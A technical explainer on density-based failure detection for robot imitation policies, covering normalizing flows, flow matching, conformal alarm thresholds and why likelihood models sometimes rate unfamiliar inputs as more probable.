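# Flow-based density models of robot policy embeddings for failure detection

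## How a density model becomes a robot failure detector

A failure detector for a learned robot policy runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when an attempt at a task is going wrong. Some detectors use density estimation. Engineers fit a probability model to the features that the policy computes during correct executions, then treat a new feature vector with low probability as a sign of trouble. The model is usually a normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network that maps data to Gaussian noise, or a continuous version trained by flow matching. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require recorded failures. The main worry is that flows trained on images can give unfamiliar pictures a higher density than the pictures they learned from, an error that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examine in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*.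 Whether the same error affects robot failure detectors depends partly on the features and partly on how the detector turns a density into an alarm.

### Imitation learning and the policy embedding

Imitation learning trains a robot from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a person steering the robot correctly through a task, such as placing a square nut on a rod. It contains a sequence of camera images and joint readings, each paired with the action the person took. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, a neural network learns by supervised learning to output the person's action from the observation. Many current policies output a short "chunk" of future actions at once, a variant that *Rewind-IL* (2026), a paper on failure detection and recovery, describes alongside single-step policies. Often the robot executes the first few actions of the chunk, and then the policy plans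 again.

A rollout is one complete attempt by the trained policy. Rollouts can fail even when the demonstrations were flawless. A small error puts the robot in a position slightly different from any in the demonstrations, which makes the policy's next prediction slightly worse, and the errors compound. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, count this among the main causes of failure, along with scene changes the demonstrations didn't cover.

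An encoder, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, supplies the policy with image features. The policy combines these with joint and gripper readings into one vector, the policy embedding, from which it chooses its action. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the detector FAIL-Detect, trains the encoder jointly with the policy and then fits density models to its output. The embedding has 274 numbers for the nut task in simulation, 4,176 for a real two-armed robot that folds a towel and 6,732 for one that cleans up a spill.

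Römer and colleagues argue for using the embedding instead of the image because unusual embeddings indicate failure more reliably than unusual pixels, and because a pretrained encoder lets a detector learn from a small dataset. Both reasons are plausible, but the encoder was trained to keep whatever helped reproduce the demonstrated actions, and that training doesn't guarantee that a strange object will get a strange embedding. If two scenes produce the same embedding, a density model that sees only embeddings can't distinguish them.

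### Why the detector learns from successes alone

The obvious alternative is a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures, but somebody has to produce the failures. Provoking them can damage the robot or its surroundings, as Römer and colleagues point out, and the range of possible failures is too wide to enumerate. Xu and colleagues describe a single policy that failed at the nut task in several ways: the nut slipped out of the gripper early in one rollout and late in another, it landed on the peg at several different tilts, and once the robot never picked it up. They also cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000 trajectories, roughly two hours of robot time, to train a classifier of failure types. That is manageable for one task, but each new task requires another round of collection, and the classifier may not recognise a kind of failure missing from its training data.

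The detector learns only what success looks like, so its designers treat failure detection as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means spotting inputs from a different source than the training data. But an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure. For example, a robot may fold a towel well even if the towel's colour is new. To avoid such false alarms, *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model to discard harmless anomalies that its detector flags, while Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only if the policy's proposed actions also look uncertain. A detector that checks frames one at a time can also miss a failure in which every frame looks ordinary and only the transition from one frame to the next is wrong. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*,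 Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) designed their detector, FoMo-FD, with such failures in mind.

### From one camera frame to a density

In the nut task, the encoder turns the camera images into features, and the policy appends the robot's state to form an embedding $x$ of 274 numbers. (In FAIL-Detect, the embedding covers the latest two time steps.) A density model converts $x$ into one number, the anomaly score, which is higher the less $x$ resembles the embeddings of correct runs. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. After the policy acts, the computation repeats with new images.

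A normalizing flow produces the density through an invertible function $f$ that sends an embedding $x$ to a noise vector $z = f(x)$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ so that the noise vectors of the training data follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density $p_Z$ has a simple formula. The density of $x$ itself then follows from the change-of-variables rule, here as in Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*:

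$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|, \qquad \log p_Z(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The first term depends only on the squared length $\|z\|^2$, the noise-space score. The second is the volume term. The matrix $\partial f/\partial x$ holds all the partial derivatives of $f$, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ stretches a small region around $x$.

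A one-dimensional example illustrates the two terms. If a feature has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the map $f(x) = 10x$ turns it into standard Gaussian noise. The map stretches space tenfold, so the volume term is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ at every point. At $x = 0$ the log-likelihood is $-0.92 + 2.30 = 1.38$. At $x = 0.3$ the noise value is 3, so the first term, the noise log-density, falls by 4.5 and the log-likelihood drops to $-3.12$. Because the volume term is constant, log-likelihood and the noise-space score rank inputs identically. In a flexible flow the stretching varies from place to place, so the two rankings can disagree. An input may map to a point far from the center of the noise distribution and still receive a high density because the map stretches space strongly around that input. FAIL-Detect computes both scores from one flow and compares them.

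For a general network the determinant is expensive, since the cost grows with the cube of the dimension. Dinh and colleagues avoid this with the affine coupling layer. The layer splits its input after the first $k$ numbers, copies those unchanged, and uses them to rescale and shift the rest:

$$y_{1:k} = x_{1:k}, \qquad y_{k+1:d} = x_{k+1:d}\odot\exp\big(a(x_{1:k})\big) + b(x_{1:k}).$$

Here $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $a$ and $b$ are neural networks of any design. No output in the first block depends on the second block, so the matrix of derivatives is triangular and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the outputs of $a$. The layer is also easy to invert, without inverting $a$ or $b$, by computing both networks from the copied half, then subtracting the shift from the other half and dividing by the scale. Each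 layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so a flow stacks many layers and alternates which half changes. The volume terms of the layers add up, and training maximises the average log-likelihood of the data.

### Continuous flows and flow matching

The stack of layers has a continuous counterpart. A network $v$ gives a velocity at every point and every moment, and an input drifts along it from data at time $\tau = 0$ to noise at $\tau = 1$:

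$$\frac{dx_\tau}{d\tau} = v(x_\tau,\tau), \qquad x_0 = x, \quad x_1 = z.$$

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018) introduced these models under the name continuous normalizing flows and proved the matching rule for densities. Written in the direction used here, it reads

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(x_\tau,\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ is the sum of the derivatives $\partial v_i/\partial x_i$. It is positive where neighbouring points move apart and negative where they move closer together. Its integral along the path is the same volume term as before, accumulated gradually. Some papers define time as running from noise to data, which flips the sign in front of the integral.

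The architecture no longer has to be restricted, but Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018) report in *FFJORD* that computing the divergence exactly takes about as much computation as $d$ evaluations of the network. For the spill-cleaning embedding, that means several thousand evaluations at each step of the numerical solver. They therefore estimate the divergence using random vectors. For a matrix $A$ and a random vector $\epsilon$ with mean zero and identity covariance, the average of $\epsilon^{T}A\epsilon$ equals the sum of $A$'s diagonal, so one random vector gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence with roughly the computation of a single evaluation. The estimate is noisy, especially when the entries of $A$ are large. On two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, Grathwohl and colleagues found that the noise added a variance of less than $10^{-4}$ to the log-likelihood over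 the validation set. Xu and colleagues nonetheless call the integrated divergence hard to estimate in high dimensions, and the way most such models are now trained is another reason to distrust it.

Training a continuous flow by maximum likelihood requires solving the differential equation over and over. The endpoint likelihood is available to good accuracy, but its cost usually keeps it out of training, as *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (2026) observes. Flow matching does without it. Take a data point $x$, draw a noise vector $z$, pick a random time $\tau$, and mark the point at that time on the straight line between the two, $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x + \tau z$. A particle that covers this line in one unit of time has the constant velocity $z - x$, and the network learns to predict it:

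$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z,\tau}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau) - (z - x)\big\|^2 .$$

This is plain regression, with no equation to solve. Many such lines pass through or near any point, and the best prediction there is the average of their velocities. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Flow Matching Guide and Code* that the averaged field carries the whole noise distribution onto the whole data distribution. They also prove that the simple loss has the same gradients as a regression on the averaged field, which cannot be computed directly. The learned flow may still follow curved paths, even though every training line was straight.

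The flow-matching loss compares only velocities, but the likelihoods used for anomaly detection also depend on the derivatives of those velocities. Suppose a learned one-dimensional field differs from the true one by $0.01\sin(1000x)$. The mean squared error is only about 0.00005, but the error in the divergence is $10\cos(1000x)$, which is as large as 10 in places. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (Huang, Transue and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in practice. On a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, a flow-matching model reached a small loss but had a much larger divergence error and learned a visibly wrong distribution. The paper also proves that a combination of the two errors bounds the distance between the true and learned distributions, and it adds a divergence penalty to the loss. An accurate flow-matching fit therefore does not guarantee that the log-likelihoods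 a detector computes from it are accurate. The noise-space score does not use the divergence, although it still depends on an accurate velocity field.

### Setting the alarm level

A score of 300 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that successful rollouts produce. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a sample of such scores into a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate, whatever the shape of their distribution. FoMo-FD uses a simple form of it. The engineers run the policy, keep $N$ successful rollouts and record the highest score in each, because a single score above the threshold at any time sets off the alarm. They then sort these $N$ scores from low to high and set the threshold to the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

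Huang, Cai and colleagues had 19 successful rollouts per task and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The threshold's position among the sorted peaks is $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. If nothing distinguishes a future successful rollout from these 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability one in twenty. This target requires at least 19 rollouts. With 18, the formula gives the 19th of 18 values, so no finite threshold carries the guarantee.

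The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts that the engineers might have collected, and the threshold from any one set can have a higher or lower rate. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that a threshold's actual rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about 13.5%. With more calibration rollouts, the rate varies less from set to set.

A constant threshold wastes information when scores rise and fall in a regular way during a task, for instance because contact with an object always produces less typical embeddings than free motion. Xu and colleagues use a time-varying band instead. They divide the calibration successes into two groups. The first group gives a mean score curve $\mu_t$ and a function $m(t)$ that describes how much the scores spread at each time step. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, with score $r_{j,t}$ at time $t$, they compute its largest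 scaled excursion above the mean,

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{r_{j,t} - \mu_t}{m(t)},$$

and the width $h$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these values. The alarm sounds when a score rises above $\mu_t + h\,m(t)$. (The paper's appendix prints the numerator with the opposite sign, which would measure dips below the mean; an upper limit needs the order given here.) The maximum over time matters, since it makes the guarantee cover the whole rollout. The band also needs enough held-out successes for its width. In simulation with their flow-matching policies, Xu and colleagues had more than 500 per task. On the real robots they had between 12 and 23, and in five of the eight hardware settings fewer than 19, so that a strict 5% guarantee was out of reach there.

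Römer and colleagues tested a threshold that doesn't use the maximum. It takes a separate quantile at every time step, so the small chances of a false alarm at each step add up over the rollout. With this threshold, their detector caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful rollouts. With the conformal band, it caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful rollouts. With a constant conformal threshold, the figures were 59% and 13%.

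Even the last two figures exceed the targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. The guarantee holds only if calibration rollouts and future successes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as when they all come from the same policy in the same conditions. Several of the test successes came from scenes that Römer and colleagues had deliberately altered, with blocks of a new size or a rope in a new position. Daily use will also break exchangeability eventually, for example when somebody bumps the camera. The researchers also reused the detector's training rollouts for calibration, though they note that the proof requires separate sets. They had only ten successes for each real-world task, which cannot support a target below one in eleven.

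The guarantee also bounds only false alarms on successes, not missed failures, as Römer and colleagues note about their own theorem. A detector that ignored the robot and drew its scores at random would satisfy the 5% bound, and would catch about 5% of the failures if they lasted as long as the successes. Calibration cannot correct a density model that suffers from likelihood inversion and rates failures as more probable than successes. The threshold would still be valid, but the failures would score below it and go undetected.

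### Demonstrations for the density, rollouts for the threshold

FAIL-Detect and FoMo-FD both fit the density model on the successful human demonstrations that trained the policy, and calibrate the threshold on successful rollouts of the policy itself. Demonstrations are plentiful for fitting because they already exist. They would be a poor choice for calibration, because exchangeability requires data of the same kind as the detector will receive in use. People and policies move differently, and a model also tends to score its own training examples as more normal than new ones.

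Huang, Cai and colleagues compared successful policy rollouts with human demonstrations held out of training. Across their tasks and camera views, the median peak score of the rollouts was 2.2% to 8.4% lower than that of the demonstrations, and the middle half of the scores covered a range 2.2% to 60.9% narrower. A threshold set from the demonstrations would therefore probably have been too high and missed some failures. Römer and colleagues instead used policy rollouts for both stages, which removes the mismatch between human and robot but leaves a much smaller training set of 10 to 50 rollouts.

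### How to read the results

The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that do. Robotics papers often report these as the true positive rate, which is the detection rate, and the true negative rate, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, and it is 50% for a detector that always or never sounds the alarm. Xu and colleagues also report a "weighted accuracy", which is easy to misread because it swaps the weights used in ordinary accuracy. It multiplies the detection rate by the share of *successful* rollouts and the true negative rate by the share of failed ones, so when 90% of rollouts succeed, the detection rate gets 90% of the weight.

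An alarm in the last second of a failed rollout counts as a detection but is of little use, so papers also report detection time, measured from the start of the rollout or from the onset of the failure. Römer and colleagues point out that a detector that flags every rollout at the first step has a perfect detection time. They also found that scores summed over the whole rollout distinguish failures mostly by their length, since failed attempts tend to run until the time limit. FoMo-FD's evaluation is stricter because each failed rollout has a labelled failure onset, and an alarm before the onset does not count as a detection. For half of the failed rollouts, the onset is the average of three annotators' times.

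All these figures depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% means chance. Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, a detector can have a good AUROC but a poor detection rate at the low false alarm rates that a working robot needs. AUROC is the usual measure in research on images, where a value well below 50% indicates likelihood inversion, meaning that the score separates the two groups but tends to be higher for normal inputs.

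## Why image density models prefer some unfamiliar images

The best-known case of likelihood inversion involves CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow built mainly from coupling layers, on CIFAR-10. The model gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, the opposite of what they expected.

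Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of house-number scores had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause the difference. The house numbers had a higher density throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models barely changed the results. Images of one constant colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

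The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. The same asymmetry appears with Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits), where only the model trained on clothing fails. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the fault in two models that are not flows, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports it in a diffusion model, a close relative of flow matching that has an equivalent continuous flow. The table gives the AUROC of the log-likelihood, in percent, from the tests by Kamkari, Ross and colleagues and those by Kirichenko and colleagues. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters.

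| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | RealNVP (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Glow (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Flow (Kamkari and colleagues) | Diffusion model (Kamkari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 10.8 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 24.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | – | – | 8.5 | 95.2 |

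Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into its two parts. The noise log-density was slightly lower for house numbers, so the noise-space score would have differed in the right direction on this pair, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. They then retrained Glow with a volume term that was the same for every input. House numbers still had the higher likelihood, so the noise-space score fails in that model as well.

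### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the coupling layers for the cause. For one value $x$ in the half that a layer rescales and shifts, the operation can take the form

$$y = e^{a}(x - m),$$

where the networks compute both $a$ and $m$ from the copied half alone. The number $m$ then acts as a prediction of $x$. If this were the flow's last layer, the value would contribute

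$$-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{2a}(x-m)^2 + a$$

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The volume term $a$ rewards strong stretching, but stretching also magnifies the prediction error and pushes $y$ away from the centre of the noise. The best compromise is $e^{a} = 1/|x-m|$, which makes the contribution $-\tfrac{1}{2} - \log|x-m|$. (The network has to estimate the size of the error in advance, since it cannot see $x$.) Reducing the error to a tenth therefore adds about 2.3 nats, or units of natural logarithm, for each value.

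In image flows the split often follows a checkerboard, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture. A network that has learned to predict hidden pixels in photographs of dogs and trucks can therefore predict them in pictures of house numbers too, and more accurately, because those pictures contain large patches of a single colour. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the largest scale outputs in such patches and in plain backgrounds. By the formula above, errors about half as large on every value would produce Glow's whole gap of 1.075 bits per dimension. The mechanism also explains the constant-volume result, because a smaller error brings $y$ closer to zero and raises the density even when $a$ is fixed.

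Hiding neighbouring pixels doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, each layer of a three-layer flow trained on clothing images saw only the top or the bottom half of the picture. Given a handwritten digit, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the second and third layers made almost perfect predictions. The top of an unfamiliar digit can't be worked out from its bottom half alone, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer then used. When the researchers narrowed the networks so that neither predicting pixels from their neighbours nor passing information between layers worked well, the clothing model gave digits a lower density than clothes. This supports the researchers' explanation, although a similarly narrowed model of celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

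### High density with almost no probability

A density must integrate to one, so raising it at the training images lowers it somewhere else, but the training objective doesn't determine where. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density $p$, finite training set, finite set of unfamiliar points and level $c$, there is a density $p'$ that equals $p$ at every training point and is at least $c$ at every unfamiliar point.

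The proof constructs $p'$ by keeping the density of $p$ unchanged inside a ball around each training point, with the balls small enough that together they hold at most half of the probability under $p$. It then spreads the remaining probability, at least one half, evenly over balls around the unfamiliar points with a total volume of $1/(2c)$. The density there is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} \div \tfrac{1}{2c} = c$. Since $p$ and $p'$ have the same training likelihood, which one a model learns depends on the architecture and training procedure.

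Held-out photographs would easily expose this $p'$, because it is zero at most of them. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives an example that is harder to detect. Suppose that a million pictures are equally probable and 10,000 others have probability zero, but a model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the 10,000, spread evenly. Each of them then has probability $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ left for each genuine picture. Yet the average log-likelihood of held-out data falls by only about 0.01, from −13.816 to −13.826. With 100 wrong pictures instead of 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough, and the fall is about 0.0001. A model can therefore have a good held-out likelihood and still assign higher probability to wrong pictures than to genuine ones.

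High dimension further reduces the penalty for such errors. If house numbers occupied a region 2.2 times narrower than the photographs' region in each of 3,072 directions, its volume would be smaller by a factor of about $2^{3494}$. A model could give house numbers about $2^{3300}$ times the density of the photographs, as Glow did, and still almost never generate one.

Kamkari and colleagues describe such thin regions by their local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data vary around a point. Their example is a three-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians. The main one is wide in two directions and very narrow in the third, while the other is wide in only one direction and has a small mixture weight $\delta$. If the standard deviation is 1 in wide directions and 0.0001 in narrow ones, and $\delta = 0.001$, the small component is ten times as dense at its centre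 as the main one but supplies only one sample in a thousand. A flow trained on images of clothing showed the same pattern, with digits having higher likelihoods and lower estimated intrinsic dimensions than clothes.

This also accounts for the asymmetry. If the unfamiliar images varied in more directions than the training images, a high density over them would add up to a large probability and the model would generate such images, which it doesn't do in practice. The geometry alone doesn't explain why the misplaced density falls on house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues attribute this to the bias of image flows toward local pixel correlations.

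### Entropy, and how a perfect model can fail

All the models so far put density in the wrong place. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that a model with no error at all could produce an inversion. Their argument uses two standard quantities. The entropy $H(P)$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples from $P$, and it grows as the distribution spreads out. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)$ is the average of $\log q(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$ over samples from $Q$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. From these definitions, the average log-likelihood that a model $P_\theta$ gives to data from $Q$ is $-D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) - H(Q)$. Subtracting this from the same expression for the training distribution $P$ gives

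$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D_{KL}(Q\|P_\theta) - D_{KL}(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

A detector needs this gap to be positive. The divergence of $Q$ from the model increases the gap, but if the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy than the training data, the entropy difference can make the gap negative.

Take $P = N(0, I)$ in $d$ dimensions and $Q = N(0, 0.25I)$, which has the same centre and half the standard deviation, and let the model equal $P$ exactly. Then

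$$D_{KL}(Q\|P) = \tfrac{d}{2}(0.25 - 1 - \log 0.25) \approx 0.318d, \qquad H(Q)-H(P) = \tfrac{d}{2}\log 0.25 \approx -0.693d.$$

The gap is $-0.375d$ nats. At $d = 274$, the length of FAIL-Detect's embedding for the nut task, the gap is about −103 nats, which favours the unfamiliar data.

An average gap doesn't guarantee that most individual inputs are in the wrong order, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. The difference between the log-likelihoods of two inputs, one from each distribution, has variance $0.531d$, or about 146 here. The inequality therefore guarantees that the unfamiliar input has the higher density in at least 98.6% of pairs. The AUROC is already only 29.5% in one dimension, and it is 2% in ten. Training on $Q$ and testing on $P$ reverses the result, with a gap of $+1.5d$, or 411 nats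 in the right direction. The noise-space score doesn't help in this example, because the perfect flow is the identity map and its volume term is zero everywhere.

Nalisnick and colleagues had already noticed that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 in this way. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the variances, summed over all the pixels of a colour channel, run from 49.6 to 53.6 for SVHN and from 59.2 to 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Using a second-order approximation that they call crude, they predict from these figures that any constant-volume Glow will assign higher likelihood to SVHN. But if a model treated pixels as independent Gaussians, the difference in variance would account for only about 0.13 bits per dimension, roughly an eighth of the gap measured with the ordinary Glow. The rest is presumably because SVHN pixels are easier to predict from one another, which also lowers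 entropy.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy account by adding faint Gaussian noise to images of house numbers, which raises their entropy. For Glow models of CIFAR-10 and of celebrity faces, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and soon approached 100%. This result fits the entropy account and the account of Kirichenko and colleagues equally well, since noise also makes a pixel harder to predict from its neighbours.

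### The typical set

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) gives an older explanation, which the Gaussian example also illustrates. Samples from a high-dimensional distribution rarely fall where the density is highest. A standard Gaussian is densest at its centre, but its samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from it, which is 16.6 for $d = 274$. The log-density there is 137 nats lower than at the centre. The region that holds nearly all the samples is called the typical set, and its members have a log-density close to the average. On this view, house numbers have a high density under the photograph model but lie outside its typical set, so a detector should also flag inputs whose density is unusually high.

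Zhang and colleagues question whether sequences outside the typical set should count as anomalies. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it isn't typical, because typical sequences have about 75 heads. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with all heads keeps the set the same size and makes its total probability slightly higher. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore give no reason to call all heads an anomaly.

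A typicality test can miss obvious changes. If each sample from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is moved onto the diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre, the cloud becomes a line but the log-densities under the original Gaussian have exactly the same distribution. Every score computed from the density alone therefore performs at chance. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, every single-input test does no better than guessing on some unfamiliar distributions, so a designer has to specify which anomalies matter.

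### Density depends on the coordinates

A deeper objection is that density depends on the choice of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information about an input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher density, because density falls where the change spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

The hyperbolic tangent, a function common in neural networks, squeezes large values towards 1. Suppose a feature $x$ follows a standard Gaussian. Its density is 0.399 at $x = 0$ and 0.0044 at $x = 3$, ninety times lower. After the change to $u = \tanh(x)$, the density is still 0.399 at the first point but 0.449 at the second. The rare value now has the higher density, although nothing about the data has changed and both densities are exact.

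Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give every point almost any chosen density. The original density must be strictly positive on a convex space, and the chosen densities must be continuous and stay above some positive number. The construction alters only one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, another change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typical set is also affected, since it depends on density.

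In the entropy decomposition, an invertible change of coordinates can affect the average gap only through the entropy terms, because it leaves the KL divergences unchanged. Rescaling every input by the same factor shifts both entropies equally, so the gap stays the same. To alter the gap, the change must stretch some regions more than others.

The theorems show that harmful coordinates exist, but not that pixels are such coordinates or that a trained encoder tends to produce them. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the problem can persist in a low-dimensional representation containing only relevant information, so picking good features doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking by density.

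### Where the explanations conflict

The main disagreement is over whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also assign high density to house numbers. Under the entropy, typical-set and coordinate arguments, it could. Zhang and colleagues reply that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with infinitely many samples. They assume that the two kinds of image never overlap, though they admit this is untestable. If they are right, the true density at a house number is zero in every coordinate system, and any high value is an estimation error.

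Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that without overlap between $Q$ and $P$, the divergence $D_{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite and no entropy difference can cancel it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the densities positive everywhere. This is true, but in pixel coordinates the density of photographs with faint noise would still be tiny at an image of a house number, so the answer doesn't explain the high densities that the models assign there.

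Two results support estimation error as the explanation for these images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 while lowering that of SVHN, and it separated the two clearly, so the architecture can represent a better solution than ordinary training finds. However, lowering the density of one unfamiliar dataset did not lower it for all the others. On Omniglot, the flow of Kamkari and colleagues had an AUROC of 8.5% and their diffusion model 95.2%, although both were trained on the same clothing pictures. The entropies of the two datasets are the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that certain energy-based models give such outliers a lower density, though its experiments suggest that those densities can be inaccurate away from the training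 data.

Kamkari and colleagues agree that the images don't overlap but reject poor fit as the cause, because their flow also gives digits a higher density than the clothing images it generates. This objection seems weaker than they suggest. A model can fit clothes well and still be badly wrong about digits, and their own account requires that error. The low intrinsic dimension explains why the error barely affects the fit to clothes, and the neighbour-prediction mechanism explains why it occurs on smooth images.

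### What carries over to vectors without pixels

A coupling layer can use any inputs that are predictable from one another, not just neighbouring pixels. When a robot moves slowly, the two time steps in FAIL-Detect's embedding should be nearly identical. A flow could learn to predict one from the other, and the prediction might work just as well while the robot is failing. A stalled robot could then receive an unusually high density for much the same reason as a plain background.

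The other explanations do not depend on the data being images. The entropy argument may even apply better to robots than to photographs. Images of house numbers and animals plausibly never overlap, but a failed rollout can share many of its frames with successful ones, and then even a perfect density model can fail to detect it. The model is most likely to miss failures whose embeddings cluster near the centre of the successful ones. Low intrinsic dimension is also plausible, since an embedding uses several thousand numbers to describe a few moving objects. The policy's encoder also fixes the coordinates without regard to density.

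Results on tabular data give some reassurance that these possibilities need not cause trouble in practice. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets and found that inversion was rare. The flow's average AUROC of 85.8% was the best of 14 methods. They attribute the rarity of inversion to the lower dimension of tabular data and the weaker correlations between features.

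Their definition of inversion is lenient, though, because it requires most rival detectors to beat the flow, each by more than a set margin. On one dataset, yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 50%, but only 7 of 13 rivals did better, one of them by just 0.0002, so it didn't count. The flow also had a constant volume term, so the more flexible kind of flow wasn't tested there. Low dimension alone doesn't prevent inversion either, since the AUROC in the ten-dimensional Gaussian example was 2%. The anomalies in these tables may simply be more scattered than the normal data. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, while FAIL-Detect's embeddings have 274 to 6,732 numbers, a range that includes the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image.

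## The same models on pretrained image embeddings

An encoder trained to recognise objects discards much of the pixel detail that misleads image flows, so its output may suit density estimation better. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with EfficientNet, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They converted each image in CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA (celebrity faces) into a vector of 1,792 features, then trained a RealNVP flow on the vectors from one dataset and tested it on those from the other two.

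The flows trained on faces and on house numbers had AUROCs of at least 99.98% against both other datasets. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 matched that against faces but reached only 73.3% against house numbers. With raw pixels, RealNVP had scored 6.0% on that pair because it usually gave house numbers the higher likelihood. The embeddings corrected that ordering, but the likelihoods of the two datasets still overlapped heavily. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that lower dimension alone can't explain the improvement, because the embeddings have 1,792 values, more than half as many as the 3,072 pixel values.

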